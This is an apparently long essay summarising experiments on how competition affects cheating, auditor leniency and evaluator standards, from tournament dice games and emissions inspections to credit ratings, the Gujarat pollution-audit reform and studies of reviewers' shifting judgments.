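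However, bigger payoffs don't always produce more lying. Benistant and colleagues cite work by Kajackaite and Gneezy in which making a lie fifty times more profitable had no effect as long as people feared exposure. In a tournament, it may matter more that an honest player can end up with nothing.

Contestants in the online experiment also overestimated each other's dishonesty, guessing that 57% of people who rolled low would lie when about 36% did. Publishing the real rate might have reassured them, but in Lyon it would have been bad news for people on the piece rate.

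### What losing does

A cheat can also affect an honest rival simply by beating them. Necker and Paetzel (2022), in *The Effect of Losing and Winning on Cheating and Effort*, had 379 people in Hamburg compete twice at a number puzzle. In each round they had five minutes to search up to 20 grids for pairs of numbers that add up to 10, and then reported their own scores. The higher scorer received €7.50 and the other €2.50. Participants learned only whether they had won or lost, and the researchers checked the worksheets afterwards.

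In the first round, winners claimed about three grids they hadn't solved and losers claimed about one. In the second round, losers claimed between two and three, and winners fell slightly to about the same level. Some convergence was inevitable, because people who happened to lie a lot in the first round were more likely to win it. To allow for this, Necker and Paetzel compared people who had solved and falsely claimed the same number of grids in the first round, so whether they won depended on which opponent they had drawn. Losers still went on to claim about 1.8 more unsolved grids than winners did.

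Cheating could therefore spread through a workplace where nobody sees anybody cheat, because an honest worker who keeps losing may start to cheat without knowing why they lost. The losers seem to have cared about the money, since losing had no such effect in a small extra session where 24 people received a flat €5 per round. Necker and Paetzel also told some people that their next opponent had the same first-round result as they did, and this made no significant difference to their cheating.

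Schurr and Ritov, by contrast, found that winning a competition made people more likely to cheat in a later, unrelated task. Necker and Paetzel suggest that winners may feel entitled to cheat only if they won honestly, and many of the winners in Hamburg had not.

### Do cheats choose contests?

The researchers decided who competed in all of these experiments. At work, people choose their jobs, so a competitive firm might have more cheating because it attracts people who cheat. Faravelli, Friesen and Gangadharan (2014), in *Selection, Tournaments, and Dishonesty*, gave a harder version of the number puzzle to 119 people in Queensland. Participants did it once for a piece rate of 1 Australian dollar per reported grid, and once in a tournament that paid 2 dollars per grid to the higher scorer and nothing to the other. They then chose one of the two payment schemes for a final round. In the compulsory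 rounds, 45% lied under the piece rate and 63% lied in the tournament.

Of the people who had lied under both schemes, 40% chose the tournament, compared with 24% of those who had never lied. After adjusting for sex, attitude to risk and other differences, Faravelli and colleagues found that people who had lied were 9 to 16 percentage points more likely to choose the tournament, depending on the definition of a liar. If half of a labour force always lied and the other half never did, liars would make up 62.5% of those who chose to compete at the 40% and 24% rates.

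Dutcher and colleagues found no link between lying and choosing to compete among students who added up numbers and then marked their own work. Everyone first worked for €0.30 per problem. Some could then choose between that rate and a contest that paid €0.50 per problem to the higher scorer and €0.10 to the lower. About 40% chose the contest, and those who had lied earlier were no more likely to choose it.

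The two experiments measured earlier dishonesty differently. Dutcher and colleagues' participants learned only after finishing the first round that they would mark it themselves, and on average they claimed only 0.58 more problems than they had solved. With so little lying, it would be hard to detect a link between earlier dishonesty and anything else. Faravelli and colleagues' participants had reported their own scores twice, including once in a tournament, before they made their choice.

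The Queensland puzzle might also have provoked lying. Of the 20 grids, 10 had a solution, and participants knew that some were impossible but not which ones. Dutcher and colleagues suggest that people who had wasted time on impossible grids may have felt entitled to exaggerate. The Queensland tournament also paid losers nothing, so an honest person had more reason to avoid it. Both samples were small, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

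Beliefs about other people's honesty affected entry in both experiments. In Queensland, nobody who cited other people's dishonesty as a reason for their choice entered the tournament. Dutcher and colleagues found that skilled people who stayed out of the contest expected more lying in it. A contest with a reputation for cheating can therefore lose some of its best honest entrants, whether or not it attracts cheats.

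When Dutcher and colleagues made people compete, those who thought they were less able than others overstated what they had solved by about 61%, compared with about 4% for those who thought they were more able. This difference did not appear under the piece rate, as the researchers' model had predicted.

Faravelli and colleagues also found something close to drift. People who did the tournament first lied more in the piece-rate round that followed than people who started with the piece rate. The effect of the competition lasted after it ended, at least within a session of two hours or less.

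### When someone else shares the fine

An athlete's coach or an engineer's boss may profit from cheating without facing any penalty. Wu and Bayer tested whether joint liability, which makes that person pay part of the fine, reduces cheating. They put 248 people in Adelaide into teams of two, in which a contestant competed and a manager took a third of the winnings. Both chose whether the team should cheat, and a computer picked one of their choices at random. The same two teams competed against each other for 20 rounds. The prize was 90 tokens, and a team that cheated had a 25% chance of being caught and fined 65 or 55 tokens. The manager paid a third of the fine under joint liability, and the contestant paid all of it otherwise.

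Sharing the fine gives the manager a reason to be honest but also makes cheating cheaper for the contestant. Wu and Bayer's model predicts that sharing a high fine will reduce cheating and sharing a low fine will increase it. They later added sessions with a fine of 40, where the increase should have been easiest to see.

| Fine | Contestant pays all: predicted | Observed | Manager pays a third: predicted | Observed |
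|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 50% | 61% | 25% | 53% |
| 55 | 50% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
| 40 | 50% | 58% | 100% | 63% |

With the highest fine, joint liability reduced cheating only in the last ten rounds, by about 11 percentage points, and the evidence was borderline (p = 0.073). With a fine of 55, it made no difference overall because contestants' cheating rose about as much as managers' cheating fell. The predicted jump at a fine of 40 didn't happen, and the small gap there shrank over time. But each of the main versions had only 14 to 17 independent groups, so a modest harmful effect could have gone unnoticed.

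About a fifth of managers chose to be honest even when they could never be fined. Some may have misunderstood the game, but reluctance to cheat would also help explain why people didn't respond to the fines as strongly as the model predicted.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Necker and Paetzel cite two studies, including one of fraud on public transport, which found that people who cheat in the laboratory also tend to cheat outside it. These studies don't show that competition affects cheating equally in both places. A tournament that doubles lying about dice might have a much larger or smaller effect on lying about sales figures.

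The stakes in these experiments were a pound or a few euros, and in most of them a liar faced no penalty. A promotion and a reputation are both worth far more, and laboratory experiments can't show whether the hope of gaining one would outweigh the fear of losing the other. Dato and colleagues expect the desire to win to be stronger among rivals who know each other and compete at something difficult, in which case anonymous dice games understate the problem.

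The experiments suggest that some people who would be honest on their own will cheat in a contest they think is unfair. They give little evidence of how long this lasts, since none followed anyone beyond a single session. Most participants also reported their own results, while an evaluator judges someone else's. Faravelli and colleagues cite a tournament experiment by Rigdon and D'Esterre in which people were more willing to inflate their own scores than to mark down an opponent's, so a person who lies about their own work may still judge other people's fairly.

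## What happens to auditors who compete for the firms they inspect?

In most audit markets, the inspected firm chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor has no direct reason to lie about the firm's work, but a client who dislikes an honest report can hire someone else next year. Studies of car inspectors and credit rating agencies suggest that this pressure makes some of them lenient, though the evidence on ratings is disputed. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. False reports fell by about 80% when plants stopped choosing and paying their auditors and independent checkers began repeating some measurements.

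### How a strict inspector loses clients

Suppose a town's only garage inspects 100 cars a year, and 20 of them should fail. The owners of those 20 cars have to come back next year because there is no other garage. Then a second garage opens and passes everything. If half of the owners who fail switch to it, the strict garage loses 10% of its customers each year, and after five years only 59 of the 100 remain. It can't win them back by inspecting more carefully, because they left to avoid careful inspections. It can start passing bad cars, or keep losing customers until it can't cover its costs. Economists call the customers' behaviour auditor shopping, or audit shopping.

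The risk of losing its licence might keep the garage honest. Suppose that passing bad cars would keep every customer but would carry some yearly chance of losing the licence. Strictness costs the garage 10% of its remaining business every year, while leniency costs it all of its business with some probability. Leniency therefore earns more whenever the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 10%. When the garage had no rival, strictness cost it nothing, so even a tiny risk was enough to keep it honest. (This assumes that the garage doesn't replace the customers it loses and has only its licence at stake.)

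The town's inspections become more lenient whether the strict garage gives in or closes, but the garage has drifted only if it gives in. If it closes, the average standard falls because the town has lost a strict inspector, as in the earlier example of coders who lose their jobs to cheats.

### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests by 11,423 stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixes the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't attract customers by charging less. Most of them also repair cars, and about half of what a garage charges for servicing and repairs is gross profit. For a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for instance, this work costs over $2,200 a year.

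Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year. A failure can also bring the station immediate repair work, but the owner can take the car elsewhere, and can get a one-year exemption if it still fails after $450 of repairs.

Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. The average station had 1.6 rivals, and nearly half had none. After adjusting for the car's age, mileage, make and model, the year of the test and the broad postal area, they found that each extra rival was associated with a 0.089 percentage point higher pass rate. Since 93% of cars passed, that is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival seems to have about three times the average effect, and the pass rate keeps rising until there are five or six rivals.

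This effect is small. Bennett and colleagues estimate that nearby competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years, equal to about 2% of failures. Earlier studies they cite, from California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail pass fraudulently. Most of the fraud must therefore come from something other than a rival within two blocks. That may be partly because two blocks is a very narrow definition of a market, since a station with nobody next door can still lose customers to one a mile away.

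The garage example also suggests why the effect might be small. A typical station failed 7% of its cars, and if failing put off 11% of those owners who would otherwise have returned, the station lost about 0.8% of its returning customers a year. In 2010 New York revoked the licences of 66 stations, or about 0.6% of them, and suspended another 109. An average station's expected losses from failing cars and from having its licence revoked were therefore similar in size, although a station that cheated heavily presumably ran a higher than average risk of losing its licence.

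Bennett and colleagues have several reasons to think that competition raises pass rates, even if places with many stations may also have better cars or mechanics who teach each other tricks. The 442 stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates didn't rise with the number of stations nearby. Competition also didn't raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

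The most convincing check compares older and newer cars, which faced different rules. Cars from 1996 onwards have an onboard computer that records faults. A mechanic can erase the record just before a test, but this also resets a set of readiness indicators, which recover only after a good deal of driving. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so erasing the record worked better on the older ones. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Better maintenance is unlikely to explain this difference, since owners had no obvious reason to treat a 2000 model very differently from a 2001 model.

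Bennett and colleagues still warn that they can't prove that competition raises pass rates, because stations choose where to open. They also compare different stations, so a higher pass rate in a crowded area could mean that stations there became more lenient, strict ones closed, or lenient ones attracted more customers. Stations with at least one rival were less likely than isolated ones to be among the strictest tenth in the state (9.1% against 10.9%), which is consistent with all three explanations.

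New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Bennett and colleagues describe this as newcomers leading a race to the bottom, which seems too strong. With no rivals nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. By the paper's estimates, a new station would need more than four rivals to become the more lenient of the two, and only about 6% of stations had five or more.

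Individual inspectors usually gain little from being lenient. Stations paid them by the hour, and undercover operations found that bribes to individual inspectors were fairly rare. Yet Pierce and Snyder, whose earlier work Bennett and colleagues cite, found that inspectors who changed jobs moved towards the pass rate of their new station. The written standard was the same at both stations, so the inspectors themselves seem to have drifted, even though the station's owner stood to lose the customers.

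### A stricter design in Sweden

Sweden opened its vehicle inspections to competition in July 2010 and tried to avoid the obvious conflicts of interest. Inspection companies may not repair cars or run any other business, so they have no repair work to protect. They set their own prices, so they can attract customers by charging less.

More competition was still associated with more lenient inspections. Between July 2010 and August 2015, the number of stations grew from 190 to 422, and the average number of rivals within 28 kilometres of a station rose from 2.5 to 8.7. Records of 22.5 million inspections allow comparisons of the same station before and after rivals arrived. When the number of competing stations rose by a third, a station's pass rate rose by about 0.8%, after allowing for national trends and local differences in income and the age of cars. The estimate rises to about 1.9% when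 it uses only the differences in competition predicted by an area's population size and density.

These figures follow individual stations, so the closure of strict stations can't explain them. But they may not entirely reflect drift, because the cars could have changed. When a new station opens, the owners most likely to try it may be those who failed at the old one. That would leave the old station with better cars, and its pass rate would rise even if it inspected as before. The pass rate at Sweden's new stations was 0.84 percentage points lower than at the established ones, which could mean that the new stations attracted worse cars or that they were stricter.

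According to the Swedish Transport Agency's *Market supervision of the vehicle inspection market*, only six officials supervise the market. Four of them mainly visit stations, and with 422 stations, each would have more than 100 to cover. The other two mostly analyse data, including the test results that companies report.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to default. The borrower usually pays for it, while investors and regulators use it for free. Many pension funds and insurers face rules that depend on ratings, so a slightly higher grade can make a company's debt much easier to sell.

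Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating market until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew faster in some industries than in others. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used these differences to study how the two older agencies responded.

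Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings. When Fitch's share was one standard deviation (about 14 percentage points) higher, roughly one company in five was rated one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, this fell to about one in nine and the evidence was weaker. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

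Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. This is worse than a general rise in grades, because investors can allow for a rise if they know about it, but they can't recover information that the ratings no longer contain.

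Auditor shopping doesn't explain these results very well. Moody's and S&P rated essentially every taxable corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the company paid them, so a company couldn't avoid a bad rating by going to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn instead suggest that competition made a good reputation less valuable. Careful analysis costs money now and pays off through future business. If an agency expects a new rival to take some of that business, it has less reason to protect its reputation by giving a current client a lower rating than the client wants.

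Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, dispute the basic finding. They also use Fitch's market share, but find no relation between it and the level of ratings after allowing for unobserved differences between industries. If they are right, the higher ratings are due to something about the industries where Fitch grew rather than to Fitch itself.

Becker and Milbourn anticipated some versions of this objection. They compared each industry with itself over time and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to profits or to the demand for debt. They also checked whether defaults had become harder to predict in the industries where Fitch was strong. Accounting figures predicted default as well there as elsewhere, so the problem seems to have been with the ratings. This makes the loss of accuracy harder to dismiss, but the rise in ratings is weak evidence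 that competition caused drift, because two such similar studies disagree. Average corporate ratings fell slightly over the period, so any inflation was relative to other industries.

Shopping for ratings is easier with structured products, which bundle mortgages or other loans into new securities. Rating agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but they need the seller's help to rate a bundle of loans. The seller can therefore avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding information. In April 2007, an analyst at one of the main agencies wrote that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it."

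*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) quotes that email and models the market for ratings. A seller has an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal of its quality. The agency proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others trust whatever rating they see. An agency that inflates a rating earns the fee, but its reputation suffers if the investment defaults.

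Two agencies can do more harm than one in this model, even if both are honest. Suppose each agency's signal is right 80% of the time. A single honest agency will give a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time. If the seller can approach two agencies whose errors are independent, at least one will give a good rating 36% of the time, and the seller can publish only that one. Published ratings therefore become less reliable, although neither agency has changed its standard. The second agency offers investors extra information, but Bolton and colleagues find that the harm from shopping outweighs it over a wide range of conditions. In *Credit Rating and Competition* (2010), Camanho, Deb and Liu also conclude from a model of reputation and fees that agencies inflate ratings more when they compete.

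In Bolton and colleagues' model, credit rating agencies inflate ratings more in a boom, when more investors are trusting and a bad investment is less likely to be exposed. They also inflate ratings more for large or regular clients. A temporary drop in accuracy caused by a boom might therefore look like a lasting change in standards.

Bolton and colleagues recommend charging the seller before the agency proposes a rating, which removes the reward for inflating it. But the seller could still hide a bad rating, so they would also require every rating to be published. Because an agency paid regardless of its rating might put less effort into its analysis, they suggest that regulators may also have to oversee its methods.

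### Can reputation keep auditors honest?

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation matters more to them than any single fee. Some economic theories predict that competition will make agencies protect their reputations more carefully, because an agency with a bad reputation loses more customers when those customers have somewhere else to go.

Competition sometimes seems to help. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that insurance companies' ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk, who found that competition had good effects among analysts who forecast companies' earnings. The investors who use those forecasts indirectly pay the analysts, who soon find out whether they were right, but a rating agency is paid by the company it judges and may wait ten or twenty years to see whether a bond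 is repaid.

The effect of competition therefore depends on who hires the auditor. Investors would prefer an accurate auditor, but the company does the hiring, and a company with something to hide would prefer a lenient one. Strobl and Xia found support for this by comparing two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged companies appeared to have more business at stake.

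### The Gujarat experiment

These studies all observe existing markets, where customers and auditors have already chosen each other. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed the market in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat had ordered industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the plant's emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

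As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed a false report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (480 dollars) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

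The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were eligible for these audits. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system. Under it, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the cost of the work and leave a small profit.

Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements. These backchecks usually happened about ten days after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their measurements matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

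Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Comparing these backchecks with the auditors' reports showed how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of airborne particle readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

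Auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, while the backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. A false figure slightly under the limit let a plant pass without looking suspiciously clean. Making up a figure was also cheaper than taking a measurement, which may be why auditors sometimes reported one just under the limit for plants that were much cleaner.

Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

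### The same auditors under two systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm under the two systems, a reading under the new system was 18 percentage points less likely to show that a plant met the limit. This was close to the 15-point difference across all firms.

The new system can't have produced the difference by attracting more honest auditors, because the difference appeared within the same audit firm. Better pay can't explain it by making auditors feel less need to cheat, since the extra income belonged to the firm wherever it was working. If auditors had behaved better simply because researchers were watching, they should have behaved better everywhere.

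A stricter version of this comparison is less certain. Duflo and colleagues measured how far each firm's figures were from the backchecks. The improvement within firms was similar in size to the one across all firms, but it might have been due to chance (p = 0.12). This test had far fewer readings because it needed plants where both an auditor and a backchecker had taken measurements.

These firms could still audit properly. In the same season, they applied the legal standard at one plant and a much looser one at another. The looser standard had probably been in use for years, which would count as drift if the auditors had once been stricter, but nobody has comparable measurements from 1996. It was easier to reverse than one might expect of an industry-wide habit. In the earlier example of contagious cheating, people's moral reluctance disappeared once everyone cheated, and only a much larger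 penalty could restore honesty. In Gujarat, changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors was enough to remove most of the false passes at the plants concerned, even while the old system continued at other plants.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system were polluting 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average reduction, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues limit the influence of the most extreme readings.

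The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It issued closure warnings or had utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Honest reports were therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters, since auditing can improve behaviour only as far as somebody acts on the findings.

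Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at 1,300 dollars per plant and the benefit at 7,300 dollars. They stress that these figures are rough, particularly the value they place on cleaner air and water.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together at every plant in the new system, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed or whether a cheaper reform would have worked as well. Testing the parts separately would have split the 473 plants into groups too small for useful results.

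The parts probably depend on each other. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, a lenient auditor would still get more work. If the regulator assigned auditors but the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring pollution, auditors would still have a reason to invent the figures. If auditors were paid more but nobody backchecked their work, they could keep the money and write the same reports, or take a bribe as well.

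The accuracy bonus began a year after the rest of the new system. Reported pollution under that system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the comparison wasn't randomised, and something else might have changed at the start of the second year. Rewarding agreement with independent evidence could in principle work for AI reviewers too.

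The backchecks may have had an effect of their own. Once the colleges began their surprise visits to plants under the old system, auditors who had recently been backchecked reported more accurately at other old-system plants. They seem to have realised that somebody might check their work there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The reform also shifts some of the trust from the auditors to the people who check them. The engineering colleges that did the checking were auditors themselves, but they were licensed for a different class of plant and so didn't compete for the same clients. Duflo and colleagues warn that over a period longer than two years, the colleges might still start colluding with the auditors.

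## Do standards also shift when nobody pays for leniency?

An evaluator's standard can shift even if nobody rewards leniency. The best evidence is that people judge each case partly by comparing it with others they have recently seen, so a run of bad cases makes a doubtful one look better. A well-known experiment also suggested that evaluators accept misconduct if it grows slowly enough, but one of its two authors no longer stands by the result. Evaluators who compete with the people they judge tend to become harsher instead.

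### Inflating an estimate slowly

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked people to approve or reject estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. Each participant saw 16 photographs of jars holding about $10, with an estimate under each. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. Half the participants saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to about $14. The others saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they also reached $14. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for the last six rounds.

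In the first study, approvers had a slight reason to be lenient. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but a computer checked one estimate in ten and fined them $5 if they had approved one that was too inaccurate. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them 56 cents, compared with an expected fine of 50 cents. Later studies also tried a flat fee and a payment of $1 for each correct verdict. The table shows the share of inflated estimates that people approved in the last six rounds.

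| Approvers' pay | Estimates rose gradually | Estimates jumped |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of approved estimates, less fines (first study) | 52% | 24% |
| 4% of approved estimates, less fines (third study) | 56% | 32% |
| Flat fee (third study) | 31% | 16% |
| $1 per correct verdict (fourth study) | 19% | 3% |

Paying for leniency raised approvals in both groups, but the gradual group approved more inflated estimates even when people were paid for accuracy. Gino and Bazerman argue that people partly failed to notice the slow change. In their second study, approvers estimated the last four jars themselves, and those who had seen a gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 after a jump. The gradual group's own estimates had moved a little over a quarter of the way to $14, so some of them were probably approving figures they didn't believe.

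Oddly, only 26% of the gradual group in the first study approved the estimate in round 11, but 61% approved the one in round 12. Both estimates were about $14, and the one in round 10 had been $13.59, so this group saw no sudden jump in round 11. Approvals in the other group also rose after round 11, from 3% to 24%. Perhaps the jar in the round 11 photograph looked emptier than the rest.

A much bigger problem is that a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper did not confirm the original result. Bazerman, who took part in the replication, reported this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the data behind their joint papers. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The Atlantic reported that a Harvard investigation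 found Gino had committed research misconduct in four other papers, but Gino denies committing misconduct. Evaluators may still be slow to notice gradual decline, but the 2009 paper is no longer good evidence for it.

Gradual temptation might also affect people's own honesty. Big Think describes an experiment in which about 60% of people cheated for $2.50 a problem if they had been able to cheat for smaller sums in earlier rounds, compared with about 30% if $2.50 was their first chance to cheat. This finding applies more to the fast coder than to the reviewer.

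### When the mix of cases changes

A reviewer's standard can also depend on how common bad work is. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students up to 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each one was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end of the range. When that share fell to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier judged not to be blue. People who kept seeing the original mix didn't change how they judged the dots.

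The same thing happened when 84 students acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 short proposals for experiments. When the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% for some students, they began to reject more of the ambiguous ones, such as a proposal to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching. A reviewer who drives out the worst cheating might also become stricter about doubtful work and not realise how much the work has improved.

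Trying to be consistent didn't prevent the shift. Levari and colleagues told some participants to judge each dot as they had judged it before, and gave others the same instruction plus an offer of $10 if they were among the five most consistent. Compared with people who received no such instruction, the group offered the bonus shifted less, but the group given only the instruction shifted more.

In the experiment relevant to gaming that spreads, blue dots rose from 6% of the total to half. Students who saw this increase became less willing to call a dot blue, though the study had only 22 students, some of whom saw a constant mix. If reviewers treat gaming the same way, they will start to pass doubtful functions as more of the functions around them are plainly gamed.

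Researchers outside Harvard have also found the effect of a changing mix. *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin* (Dolan, 2022) describes work by Sean Devine and colleagues, who found that seeing many thin bodies changed what people considered a normal weight among women.

But rarity can also make people report less of something. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching images for targets usually miss a larger share of them when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to report one. A reviewer who reacted like this would become stricter as gaming spread. Which effect applies may depend on the task. Deciding whether a function relies too heavily on stored answers is a bit like deciding where blue ends, while looking through a long program for one hidden trick is more like searching an image.

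### If gaming rises slowly

The penny and dot experiments both suggest that reviewers will become more lenient if gaming rises slowly, but they differ on which work will pass review and whether the speed of the rise matters. Suppose each function has a score for how heavily it relies on stored answers, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely), and two reviewers judge the functions in different ways.

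The first reviewer compares each function with the last one approved, and rejects it if it is at least 1 point worse. If the coders' functions start at a score of 2 and get worse by half a point a week, this reviewer will approve functions that score 9 after 14 weeks, but would have rejected a sudden jump from 2 to 9. This is roughly how Gino and Bazerman thought their approvers behaved, although real people were less firm. By the last round of the first study, 37% of those who had seen a sudden jump were also approving the inflated estimates.

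The second reviewer at first rejects everything above 4, but raises that limit by half a point whenever the average of recent work rises by a point. If the average goes from 2 to 5, the limit becomes 5.5, so a function that scores 5 now passes. A function that scores 9 still fails, even if every coder in the company submits work like it. This is closer to Levari and colleagues' results, in which people changed their minds about the dots in the middle of the range but still recognised the bluest ones.

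Once the average has risen, how quickly it rose makes no difference to the second reviewer. In one of Levari and colleagues' experiments, people's judgments shifted about equally whether blue dots became rare gradually or all at once. The researchers didn't test a sudden increase, but if an increase works the same way, a company can't count on a sudden rise in gaming to keep its reviewers alert to doubtful cases. Since the penny result failed to replicate, real reviewers are more likely to behave like the second one.

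A reviewer like this will also underreport the rise in gaming. Suppose that 10 of every 100 functions are plainly gamed and 20 are doubtful, and that the reviewer rejects all the plainly gamed ones and 12 of the doubtful ones. If plainly gamed functions rise to 30 and the reviewer now rejects only 6 of the doubtful ones, total rejections rise from 22 to 36. The company's records show 14 more rejections, although there are 20 more plainly gamed functions.

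The shift could also distort trend scoring. A batch of January's functions contains January's mix of good and bad work, which may bring back January's standard, so scattering the old functions among June's submissions would be safer. The company could also try to prevent the shift by adding enough known honest functions to the queue to keep the share of gamed ones constant, since people who saw a constant mix of dots didn't change how they judged them.

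Such a shift may not count as drift. Each of the dot experiments took place in a single session, and a standard that follows the mix of cases may return to normal when the mix does. In a workplace, though, the mix could stay bad for years.

### Judging a competitor

So far, the evaluator has had nothing to lose if the work passes. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) studied evaluators who did have something to lose. In groups of eight, 160 students spent half an hour printing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier to count and rate the envelopes independently.

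Some students earned a piece rate of $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others earned the same rate and competed for a $25 bonus for the highest adjusted output. In one version of this tournament, only a supervisor's assessment counted towards pay, so marking down a rival gained nothing. In the other, pay depended on the average assessment from the supervisor and the other students. The 2007 working-paper version gives the average number of envelopes per worker, adjusted for quality:

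| | Letter carrier's assessment | Other students' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, students' ratings don't affect pay | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, students' ratings affect pay | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their ratings affected pay, students marked each other down by about two envelopes, or 21%. When the ratings didn't matter, they still marked each other down by about one. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional response to competition, which would make it harshness without a financial incentive. However, the evidence for it is borderline (p = 0.09), so their estimate that emotion accounts for 47% of the marking down in the tournament where ratings affected pay is also uncertain. The slight generosity under the piece rate could easily be due to chance.

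Most of the unfairness was subtle. Students could justify a low mark for quality more easily than a wrong count, and they tended to underrate the quality of rivals who had produced as much as they themselves had. But when ratings affected pay, there were nine blatant cases in which a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

The prospect of unfair ratings also reduced students' output. They filled an average of 14.8 envelopes in the ordinary tournament but only 12.3 when rivals' ratings affected pay, which was fewer than under the piece rate. Only 60% of the students in the tournament with rivals' ratings expected the others to report their output correctly. The drop in output disappeared once the researchers accounted for these expectations.

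*Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) found something similar in a task where quality is even harder to measure. Participants drew pictures on a computer, submitted each one to an exhibition of their choice, and anonymously reviewed other people's. According to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, one researcher's account in The Conversation, 144 people took part and each reviewed three pictures per round on a scale from 0 to 10.

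In one version, every picture accepted for an exhibition earned a fixed reward. In the competitive version, the successful artists split the reward, so rejecting one of four would raise the others' shares from a quarter to a third. Many reviewers in this version deliberately gave low scores to people who had submitted to the same exhibition as they had. Reviewers also agreed with each other less.

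Competition made the pictures more varied and innovative, though outside raters, who supplied 23,627 ratings, didn't find them significantly more creative. According to those ratings, reviewers under competition rejected more good pictures, while those without it accepted more poor ones. The extra rejections therefore didn't raise the average quality of the pictures on display.

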